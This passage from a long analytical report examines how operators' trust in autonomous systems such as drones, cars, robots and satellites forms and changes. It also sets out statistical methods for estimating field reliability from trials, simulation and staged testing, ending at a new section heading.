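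Unreliable systems also create work. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots reported a higher workload from an unreliable drone than from reliable ones, presumably because they had to watch it more closely. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload. An operator can keep up this extra watching in a short trial, but may tire over a long deployment and stop watching the drone even though it has not become more reliable.

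Time pressure has much the same effect on an air-defence crew. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports a September 2026 talk to an Air Force conference by Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells anti-drone weapons. Hiatt said that trust in the system is crucial when drones arrive in large numbers and the crew has only seconds. According to Hiatt, the officer in charge worries less about cost than about running out of interceptors. A trial with plenty of interceptors would remove that worry, and with it a strong reason to rely on an alternative weapon. Hiatt would like people to start the process and eventually leave the loop. Hiatt has a commercial interest in that outcome, and time pressure is as much a reason to check the system's reliability as to increase trust in it.

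#### The strike on Minab

Some press reports partly blame over-reliance on AI for a mistaken strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers the strike and the role of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Reports citing US officials also blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

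Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

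The total of a thousand targets in a day does not show how long anyone spent on the school. It averages one target every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would each have had 72 minutes per target. Palantir's reply could be true and still not clear the people who used the software, because a program can work as designed on old data while its users trust the result too much. But even careful users would have found no discrepancy if they had checked the target against the same old data.

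To establish over-reliance, investigators would need to know what the operators saw, how much time they had, whether newer images were available to them, and how often they had rejected the system's suggestions. That information has not been published, so Minab remains a disputed case.

### Novelty wearing off

As people get used to a system that mostly works, they tend to trust it more and check it less. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine being on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an exciting safari trip with no phone and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help. The robot generally worked well until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row. If a participant chose the safari trip on all three days, the cat died.

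Trust rose quickly with repeated successes, and participants checked less and less. Three weeks of success is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, although their growing confidence was understandable. Even a robot with an independent 13% chance of failing each day would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 21 days without a failure. The participants were also watching videos about an imaginary cat, and real owners might have kept checking for longer.

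Real drivers seem to relax in a similar way. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people through a four-week field trial of Pilot Assist, which controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane while the driver stays responsible. In the third and fourth weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel when they used the system than when they drove without it. The pattern differed between the three groups, which had only nine or ten drivers each. The trial measured behaviour, so it cannot show whether the drivers trusted the system more or had just got used to it.

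An afternoon's trial would test drivers before they have come to rely on the system. It might even suggest that they distrust it, because people are often wary of a machine they have never used. After a month of good service that wariness has gone, and drivers may not be watching when a rare failure occurs.

Experience lowers trust when the system behaves erratically. A participant in the Southampton study who works with underwater vehicles said that trust builds when a vehicle does the same thing in the same conditions, and falls after even slight variations. He also caught himself treating the vehicles like sheepdogs, as if they had some basic intuition, although he knew how they were programmed. An Army helicopter pilot said that unexpected events he cannot explain damage his trust most, because he doesn't know whether they will happen again.

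### Training

Training can raise or lower trust, depending on what it teaches. The Patriot crews' training had encouraged trust, but the Army major in the Southampton study wanted big field exercises to find out what a system cannot do. Training of that kind may lower trust while improving its calibration. Another participant complained that developers had added automation to help users and then failed to train them properly. Such users may not know when to step in, and so may trust the system too little or too much.

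A US Army experiment shows that substantial training does not guarantee trust. Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied 12 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 (*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, 2022). Eight worked in pairs, an operator and a gunner, to control an armed robotic vehicle from inside another armoured vehicle. The other four crewed the vehicles that carried them. The soldiers trained in a simulation and then on the real vehicles before taking part in live-fire exercises.

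The four robotic-vehicle crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements, scoring at least 70 out of 100. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, which was slow to find and hit its targets.

The soldiers' trust in the robotic vehicles was low. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the operators rated the vehicles an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.86 for safety. The gunners' averages were 3.50 and 3.67. Soldiers were slow to adopt the new technology and did many tasks by hand that the system could have done.

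The gunnery scores are not enough to establish whether this was undertrust, as it appears to be, because they measure the combined performance of soldiers and machines, and the soldiers were doing much of the work. The robotic vehicles were at an early stage of development, with technical faults and a speed limit in autonomous mode, so the operators may have been right about them. To calculate a calibration gap, the Army would have needed to measure the success rate of the autonomous functions separately and ask the soldiers to predict it. Brewer and colleagues also don't report separate ratings from the simulation, so it is unclear whether trust fell when the soldiers moved to the real vehicles.

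### Orders and colleagues' stories

An order to use a system raises reliance directly. It may also raise trust, if soldiers assume that their superiors have checked the system. In a trial, a volunteer who can switch the system off therefore reveals more about trust than a soldier ordered to leave it on. Orders can also limit reliance. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making US Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. An airman who trusts an agent but lacks permission to let it act would appear in a log to distrust it.

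Stories from colleagues can raise or lower trust, and probably matter most to people with little experience of their own. One analyst in the Southampton study said that somebody always has a story about a satnav and concludes from it that the new system can't be trusted either. With Auto-GCAS, the Air Force hoped that stories would raise trust. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions press reports that the system had saved its first F-16, over Syria, and says that researchers hoped to see more such reports. Most pilots will never need such a rescue, so they must rely on other people's accounts of whether the system works.

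At Fort Carson, opinions seem to have spread within the crews. The gunners rated the vehicles' autonomous capabilities at only 2.00 out of 7, although they did not use the autonomous driving themselves. Brewer and colleagues think the operators, who did use it, may have influenced them. If so, the ratings were not independent, and the eight questionnaires provided less information than eight separate opinions would have.

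Other experiments found weaker effects. In the cat-feeding scenario, other people's reports and a demonstration of the robot's skills made little difference or wore off, while participants' own experience mattered much more. The fighter pilots who worked with an unreliable drone did not lose trust in similar drones, though Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that this single study needs replication. Neither experiment rules out the satnav effect, because all the participants had the chance to see for themselves how the system performed, whereas someone who refuses to try a system after hearing a bad story does not.

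### Do laboratory findings transfer?

Evidence from psychology as a whole suggests that laboratory research on trust has some use in the field. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, collected 217 comparisons between results from the laboratory, or other less realistic conditions, and results from the field or more realistic conditions. The comparisons came from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Each compared the size of an effect, such as how strongly a leader's style is related to a team's performance, expressed as a correlation between −1 and 1.

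Mitchell found a correlation of 0.71 between laboratory and field effects after excluding one possible outlier. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman had found almost the same correlation, 0.73, across 38 comparisons in 1999. But the correlation in Mitchell's data varied widely with the area of research and the size of the effect. It was far higher in industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, than in social psychology.

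| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that reversed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small effects, all fields | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium effects, all fields | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large effects, all fields | 0.83 | 3% |

Research on trust in autonomous systems resembles both fields, since it studies attitudes, but often those of people working with equipment. The size of an effect is therefore a better guide to whether it will hold outside the laboratory. In the studies with written descriptions of AI applications, the difference in trust between good and bad systems was very large, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8. Effects of that size usually hold, so a tester can be fairly confident that people in the field will also trust a good system more than a bad one. The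 link between stated trust and reliance is small, averaging 0.15 in Patton's review, and nearly one in four small effects in Mitchell's data reversed direction outside the laboratory.

Even a high correlation between laboratory and field effects leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one result. The average difference between the two was only 0.01, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect of 0.17. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell advises judging whether results transfer "finding by finding, setting by setting".

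His data also compare effects rather than levels of trust, so they don't measure the trust gap directly. Suppose that in a trial, operators who receive explanations from a robot expect it to succeed 90% of the time, and operators without explanations expect 80%. In the field, the figures are 75% and 65%. Explanations add 10 points in both settings, which would count as perfect transfer in a comparison like Mitchell's. Yet trust is 15 points lower in the field for both groups. A developer could safely conclude from the trial that explanations raise trust, but not that operators in the field would still expect the robot to succeed 90% of the time.

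## Estimating field reliability from trials and simulation

A tester can use a formula to estimate a system's performance in the field if they know which conditions it will meet, how often it will meet them, and how often it succeeds in each. No formula predicts users' trust in the field from their trust during a trial.

### Reweighting by the operational profile

A system's operational profile is the set of conditions it meets in use, together with how often each occurs. To estimate success in the field, the tester multiplies the frequency of each condition by the success rate in it, then adds up the results:

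field success = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Here p₁ is the share of field runs in condition 1, s₁ is the success rate in that condition, and so on.

Suppose the delivery robot completes 99% of its runs in easy conditions and 70% in hard ones, such as the floods and crowds described earlier. If 90% of test runs are easy, its success rate in the test will be 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%. If only half of field runs are easy, that rate will drop to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 70% = 84.5%, a fall of 11.6 percentage points, even though the robot performs as well in each condition as it did in the test.

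A developer who quotes the 96.1% as a forecast assumes that the field has the same mix of conditions as the test. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy tests of deep-learning classifiers rely on the same assumption. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) identified only two recent works that explicitly considered the operational profile, the mix of conditions expected in use, when testing machine-learning components.

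Researchers have since applied the method to AI agents. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups the tasks given to a team of agents into classes by features that predict difficulty, such as task type and the amount of evidence available. It assesses each agent's failure rate in each class and weights the results by how often each class appears in a usage log.

A short log leaves those frequencies uncertain, so the paper calculates a range for each one. In the standard version of this method, if m of M logged runs fall into a condition, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that the assessor chooses. With s = 2, a condition that never appears in a log of 20 runs could make up as much as 2/22, or 9%, of use. These ranges allow for different starting assumptions but not for all the chance variation in a short log, which can be larger than the ranges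 themselves.

The formula gives no weight to a condition that nobody listed. If 5% of the robot's field runs are on ice, where it always fails, its true success rate is 0.95 × 84.5%, or about 80%, but the formula still gives 84.5%. A condition can also be too broad. If the "rain" in the test was drizzle and the rain in the field is a downpour, the tester will weight rain correctly but use the success rate for drizzle.

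Testers can also include a far larger share of hard runs than the field would contain, as long as they reweight the results afterwards. This can make the field estimate more precise. In a test of 500 runs with 10% in hard conditions, only 50 runs show how the robot performs in those conditions, and the 95% margin of error on the field estimate is about 6 percentage points. If half of the 500 runs are hard, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

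### What a test without failures shows

A robot that completes every run in a test may still fail in the field. Let f be its probability of failing in a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of f at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 3/300, so the developer can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 470 runs to claim a rate below 1%.

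This limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose that 270 of the 300 clean runs were in easy conditions and 30 were in hard ones. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% in hard conditions. If half of the field runs are hard, the robot could fail in about 5% of all field runs, five times the 1% limit first calculated.

The runs also have to be independent. If the robot made ten runs a day for 30 days, and each day's weather determined whether all ten succeeded or all ten failed, the test amounts to 30 independent runs and the limit is about 10%.

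#### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to autonomous cars. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this would require them to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

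Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive if some failures occurred. The times in brackets are for the same hundred cars.

| Kind of failure | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | To estimate the rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
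| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The distances in the middle column are long because estimating a rate precisely requires observing many failures. Estimating a death rate to within 20%, for example, requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Even these distances are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and constant, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

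"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", at least where deaths and injuries are concerned. It calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Much larger fleets now exist. Waymo's April 2026 recall covered up to 3,791 driving systems, and that many cars, driving day and night, would cover the distance in about four months. Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would still take them almost 14 years. Cars that carry the public also produce this evidence only after deployment, so it does not settle what to require before release.

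A developer also can't simply add up miles from different software versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version, and most developers would want to update their software long before 14 years had passed.

The national road death rate includes deaths on motorcycles and on rural roads at night, so it is a poor benchmark for a robotaxi that only drives in cities. A fair comparison would use the death rate of human drivers, reweighted to match the kinds of road the robotaxi drives on.

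### Combining a test with earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound takes no account of what was known about the system before the test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) object that analyses such as Kalra and Paddock's ignore what the developer already knows. An engineer may have good reasons to expect a car to be safe, such as a backup system or the results of earlier verification.

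Bayesian inference can combine other evidence with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to specify a prior, a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Nobody can justify every detail of that distribution, and when failures are rare, the details can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state less, such as only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the reliability claim.

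Suppose the developer wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than b, a less demanding figure than ε. The least favourable prior then puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above b. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the claim of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a delivery robot fails at most once in 1,000 runs, 83 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 100. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 325 such runs, one who starts at 10% needs about 570, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

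The method can therefore require more than the 300 runs given by the simple bound, although the two 95% figures mean different things. The Bayesian figure is a probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's prior confidence. The simple bound only excludes failure rates that would have made a test with no failures very unlikely, and does not give a probability that the claim is true.

If an assessor is already 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, then by the same formula, 76 million miles without a death would be enough for 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers. That is far less than 275 million miles, but it would still take Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars three and a half years.

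Being 90% confident before the car has driven far also seems hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge brings substantial advantages if the design supports strong expectations of safety, but notes that machine learning rules out most established methods for gaining such assurance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers who answered Kalra and Paddock concedes that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and depend heavily on the confidence people had beforehand.

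#### What the method assumes

The method is conservative only in how it chooses a prior. The formula above still assumes that the runs are independent, the operational profile is stable and the software does not change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by letting assessors also state how confident they are that one run's result affects the next.

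Poor records can undermine the method too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. In their illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. A coarse log would record four failures without distinguishing the two types. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

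Even counting the failures is difficult, because when the monitor stops the car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts must infer it from the recorded data, so the count depends on their model of how the car and other road users would have moved.

Each software update makes the miles driven before it less relevant. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's cars. These models describe how failure rates change as developers fix faults, and the researchers consider them useful for planning tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that an update can also make a system less reliable, so each version still needs some road tests of its own.

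### Scenario libraries and rare events

Simulation is the obvious way to get more runs. Developers build libraries of scenarios, each describing a situation and how it unfolds. In one, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van. The developer can vary the distance, the robot's speed and the light, and rerun every version after each software update without endangering anyone.

To estimate a system's success rate in the field from scenario tests, the developer has to give each scenario a frequency, as with any other condition in the operational profile. The share of scenarios passed is not enough, because a robot that passes 990 out of 1,000 may meet the other ten every day or once in ten years. Salako and Muhammad cite researchers who want a stronger statistical basis for scenario tests, including rules for when to stop testing and ways to estimate the remaining risk.

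Some developers turn recorded drives into simulated scenarios. In the simulations that need the least computation, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these with simulations that need more computation, in which other road users react to the car. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for how often a car at an intersection came within a second of a collision. A car that passes a replay may therefore perform quite differently once other drivers respond to it.

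Even a perfect simulator would produce few dangerous events if it copied their real frequencies. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 10,000 deliveries, and the robot hits the pedestrian in 2% of those cases, there will be an average of two collisions per million deliveries. A tester would need 50 million runs at these frequencies to see about 100 collisions.

In importance sampling, a form of accelerated testing, the tester makes an event much more common than it really is, then corrects the estimate. If the pedestrian appears in half of 10,000 simulated runs, the robot will have about 100 collisions. The pedestrian appears 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000 times as often as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. The estimate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or again two in a million.

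The tester has saved almost 50 million runs but still needs to know how often pedestrians really step out. If they step out once in 2,000 deliveries, the true risk is five times as high. The simulator's 2% figure also has to be accurate, and oversampling does not check it. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, note that robotics researchers usually apply the method to real runs and use the simulator mainly to decide which conditions to oversample.

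### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A tester can measure a simulator's error by repeating some of the simulated runs in reality. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 94% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester picks 100 of these at random and has the real robot repeat them with the same routes, loads and weather. In those 100 runs, the robot succeeds 93% of the time in simulation and 85% in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 94 − 8 = 86%.

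The tester can also reach 86% by starting with the real result, 85%, and adding one point because the 100 chosen runs were slightly harder than average. The simulated success rate was 93% in those runs and 94% overall.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this correction in a method called SureSim. It removes the simulator's average error, but the result may be less precise than the 85% from the real runs alone. The precision depends on whether the same runs succeed in simulation and in reality. The totals of 93 and 85 could arise in very different ways:

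| What the tester uses | Pairs with the same result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 real runs only | – | ±7.0 points |
| Correction, if every real success was also a simulated success | 92 | ±5.3 points |
| Correction, if all 7 simulated failures were real successes | 78 | ±9.1 points |

The correction is an average of 100 differences. If every real success was also a simulated success, the simulator was wrong in only eight pairs, and too optimistic each time. If all seven simulated failures were real successes, it was wrong in 22 pairs, 15 times too optimistic and seven times too pessimistic. The average is −8 points either way, but with 22 errors it would vary more from one set of 100 pairs to another. A million more simulated runs would not help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the pairs.

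Luo and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the simulator less weight when it predicts individual runs badly. With n pairs and k additional simulated runs, the best choice of weight gives

variance of the estimate = (variance of one real result ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, run by run. With a very large number of simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25%, and one of 0.1 removes only 1%. High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation when most runs succeed. In the better case for the delivery robot, 92 of the 100 pairs agree, but the correlation is only about 0.65.

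#### Measured savings

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them down in the right place. For one control program, the correlation across objects was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulated ones, the confidence interval was 14% narrower than with real trials alone, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

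When they left out one of the second program's four starting positions for the object, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The omitted position was hard in both simulation and reality, and its difference from the other positions seems to have produced most of the original correlation. A tester who already estimates success separately for each condition may therefore gain less from a simulator than the overall correlation suggests.

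Luo and colleagues found a much larger reduction in the number of real runs needed for cars. They reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and measured how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections. The simulated and real measurements had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated runs, with 781 additional simulated runs, gave as narrow a confidence interval as 807 real runs. Part of this correlation may come from the reconstruction itself, since the simulated car met the same vehicles in the same places.

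For a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulated runs helped very little. A statistical model that also accounted for the command raised the correlation to 0.62. Even then, the variance of the estimate fell by only 6%, because fitting the model used 50 of the 200 pairs.

#### Rare failures and changes in the field

Paired runs cannot confirm a simulator's estimate of very rare failures. If the simulator gives a collision rate of two in a million and none of the 100 real runs ends in a collision, the zero-failure bound still allows a real rate of up to 3%. Luo and colleagues therefore restrict their claims to average performance.

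The corrected estimate also holds only for the mix of conditions in the tester's runs. Suppose the simulator overestimates reliability by 2 points in easy conditions and 14 points in hard ones. The average error is 8 points if the runs are split equally between the two, but 11.6 points if 80% of field runs are hard. The tester should therefore calculate a separate correction for each condition before reweighting the results to match the field.

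Mahboob and colleagues propose a method that does not need a faithful simulator. Before each real run, an algorithm uses a collection of simulators to bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. Runs with larger bets count for more in the final estimate. Mahboob and colleagues prove that this estimate beats a plain average only if the weighting reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. A simulator with the wrong success rates could still be useful if it correctly predicts which runs will go better.

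### How well simulators predict real robots

Much of the recent research concerns robot arms controlled by policies, which are programs that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Researchers run several policies in simulation and in reality, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates.

Some simulators reconstruct a real place. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user films a scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional model with simulated physics. *DREAM* (2026) also tests policies in a reconstruction of the real scene.

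Other simulators are AI models that generate video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked one against more than 1,600 real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *ProWorld* (2026) use the same approach, and *ViTacWorld* (2026) also generates what the robot's touch sensors would record.

| Source | What it compared | Correlation with real success | Error in the simulated success rate |
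|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Several policies in different scenes | 0.9 on average | Not given here |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 | Too low |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.989 | Not given here |
| *ViTacWorld* | Three versions of a policy on four tasks | 0.863 | 9 points too low on average |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | Mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
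| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 | Too high when real success is low |

These correlations are high, but they measure something different from the run-by-run correlations in SureSim and *Sim2Val*. A simulator that overestimated every policy's success rate by exactly 20 points would have a correlation of 1. It would correctly identify the best policy, but its forecast of that policy's success rate would need correcting. *ViTacWorld* ranked the three versions correctly on every task, yet one of its success rates was 26 points off.

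#### Agreement on individual runs

Two recent papers compared individual simulated runs with real ones. In one of them, *SO-101 Bench* (2026), the simulated and real runs had the same result between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the run succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. The main cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place.

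Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 points, and the paper recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success. That advice does not carry over to the simulators in *DREAM*, *ViTacWorld* and Google DeepMind's study, which mostly underestimated real success, so a tester has to measure the direction of the error each time.

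*TAPESIM* (2026), which simulates robots handling adhesive tape, shows how misleading agreement between simulated and real results can be. In one version of the simulator, 69% of the runs in a peeling task had the same result as in reality. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of real successes and real failures that it predicted correctly, was 50%, the same as if it had predicted one result every time. Better models of the tape raised agreement to 81% and 82%, and balanced accuracy to 73% and 76%.

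#### Differences between kinds of change

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks, using five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.73 for VLA-Arena, 0.40 for SIMPLER and 0.79 for REALM.

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but 0.24 when they changed the lighting or image quality. SIMPLER showed the opposite pattern, with 0.09 for rewording and 0.70 for visual changes. Someone who validated VLA-Arena on reworded instructions and then used it to predict the effect of poor lighting would be badly misled.

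Chance could explain some of these differences, because each correlation is based on only five policies. With so few, even a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. Each combination of policy, task and type of change also had only five real runs.

The researchers improved REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 by first training the policies briefly on simulated examples. Jain and colleagues also found that a little of this training helped. It adapts the policies to the simulator's visuals, but the policy tested is then not quite the one the developer will deploy. *A Practical Recipe* warns that too much of it can hide how well a policy handles new situations.

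#### Finding failures

Simulators can also help find failures, even if the success rates they predict are inaccurate. Google DeepMind's researchers edited images of real scenes to add hazards, such as a sharp object near a laptop, and looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos. They reproduced some of that behaviour on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of this research, cites that result alongside the simulator's underestimates of success. A developer can confirm a failure like this with a few real runs, but needs hundreds or thousands to confirm that a failure is rare.

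## Staged testing with real operators

Developers can use a simulator to help estimate how often a system will succeed, but not to learn whether the crew will understand and accept it. To find that out, they test in stages, starting with computer models and then adding real hardware, surroundings and users, so that most faults appear while they are still harmless and cheap to fix. Space agencies and armed forces have written detailed procedures for such testing, partly because nobody can undo the damage when a satellite or an armed drone fails in use.

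### Nine levels of trust

NASA has long rated technologies on a nine-level readiness scale, from a basic principle to a system that has worked on real missions. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, propose two such scales for autonomous spacecraft, one for technology readiness and one for trust. They developed them for a group set up by NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Their running example is a hypothetical satellite that uses a neural network to dock with another satellite.

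| Trust level | Who must be satisfied | With what | In the docking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept is acceptable | The approach seems reasonable |
| 2 | Designer | Performance is understandable | Simulations turn out as expected |
| 3 | Tester | Performance is acceptable and understandable | Simulated tests go well |
| 4 | Tester | The same, in several conditions, including ones that could cause errors | Tests go well in several conditions |
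| 5 | Operator | The same, in a simulated environment | A stand-in for the satellite docks on the ground |
| 6 | Operator | The same, in a relevant environment | The software runs on the flight hardware |
| 7 | Operator | The same, in an operational environment | The satellite does pre-planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Operator | The same, in several conditions, including ones known to cause errors | It docks from many starting points and does other tasks |
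| 9 | All operators | The same, across the whole community | Operators ask for the system |

Hobbs and colleagues write that operators must evaluate a system directly before it can advance beyond level 5. By their own definitions, though, operators already decide whether it reaches level 5, so testers alone can take it no further than level 4.

Designers and testers make poor substitutes for operators. They know how the software works, so a manoeuvre that looks logical to them may baffle someone who has only a display to go by. They also have less to lose, because an operator answers for the mission while an engineer mostly risks complaints from managers and operators. Trust involves vulnerability, so an engineer's acceptance is weak evidence that an operator will accept the system. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who thought a single mistake by an automated system would probably lead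 pilots to switch it off.

Testers look for errors at level 4, but operators need not see the system in conditions known to cause errors until level 8. An operator could therefore reach level 7 having seen only successes, much like the people in the cat-feeding experiment who checked on the robot less and less. It would be safer to show operators some failures at level 5, when the satellite is still a simulation.

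"Acceptable" also has no numerical threshold. If all 20 operators who try a system accept it, up to 14% of all operators could still reject it, by the same formula as for a test without failures, so level 9 would require a much larger group. The proposal has separate scales for trust and maturity because operators can be overconfident in an immature system or underconfident in a mature one. But the levels are only ranks, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the calibration gap.

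#### Real conditions without the full risk

The step from level 6 to level 7 is the hardest for a docking satellite, because a collision in orbit creates debris that can cause further collisions. One solution is to dock a real satellite with a simulated one. Another is to fly two real satellites 50 km apart while their software treats them as 1 km apart. Both test the software with real sensors and thrusters without risking a crash.

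Operators can also let the software decide what to do but stop it before it acts. NASA did this with AEGIS, which chooses rocks for a Mars rover to examine. The rover's team let AEGIS work through more and more of the planning steps before it took any measurements. NASA first sent AEGIS to Opportunity in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years and the team was more willing to take a risk. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and NASA then included it in the main mission of the next rover, Perseverance.

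This method works better for choosing rocks than for docking, because operators cannot see what a satellite would do after its first move unless it makes that move. In the docking example, the satellite therefore proposes one phase at a time, waits for permission and then carries it out.

### From a computer model to orbit

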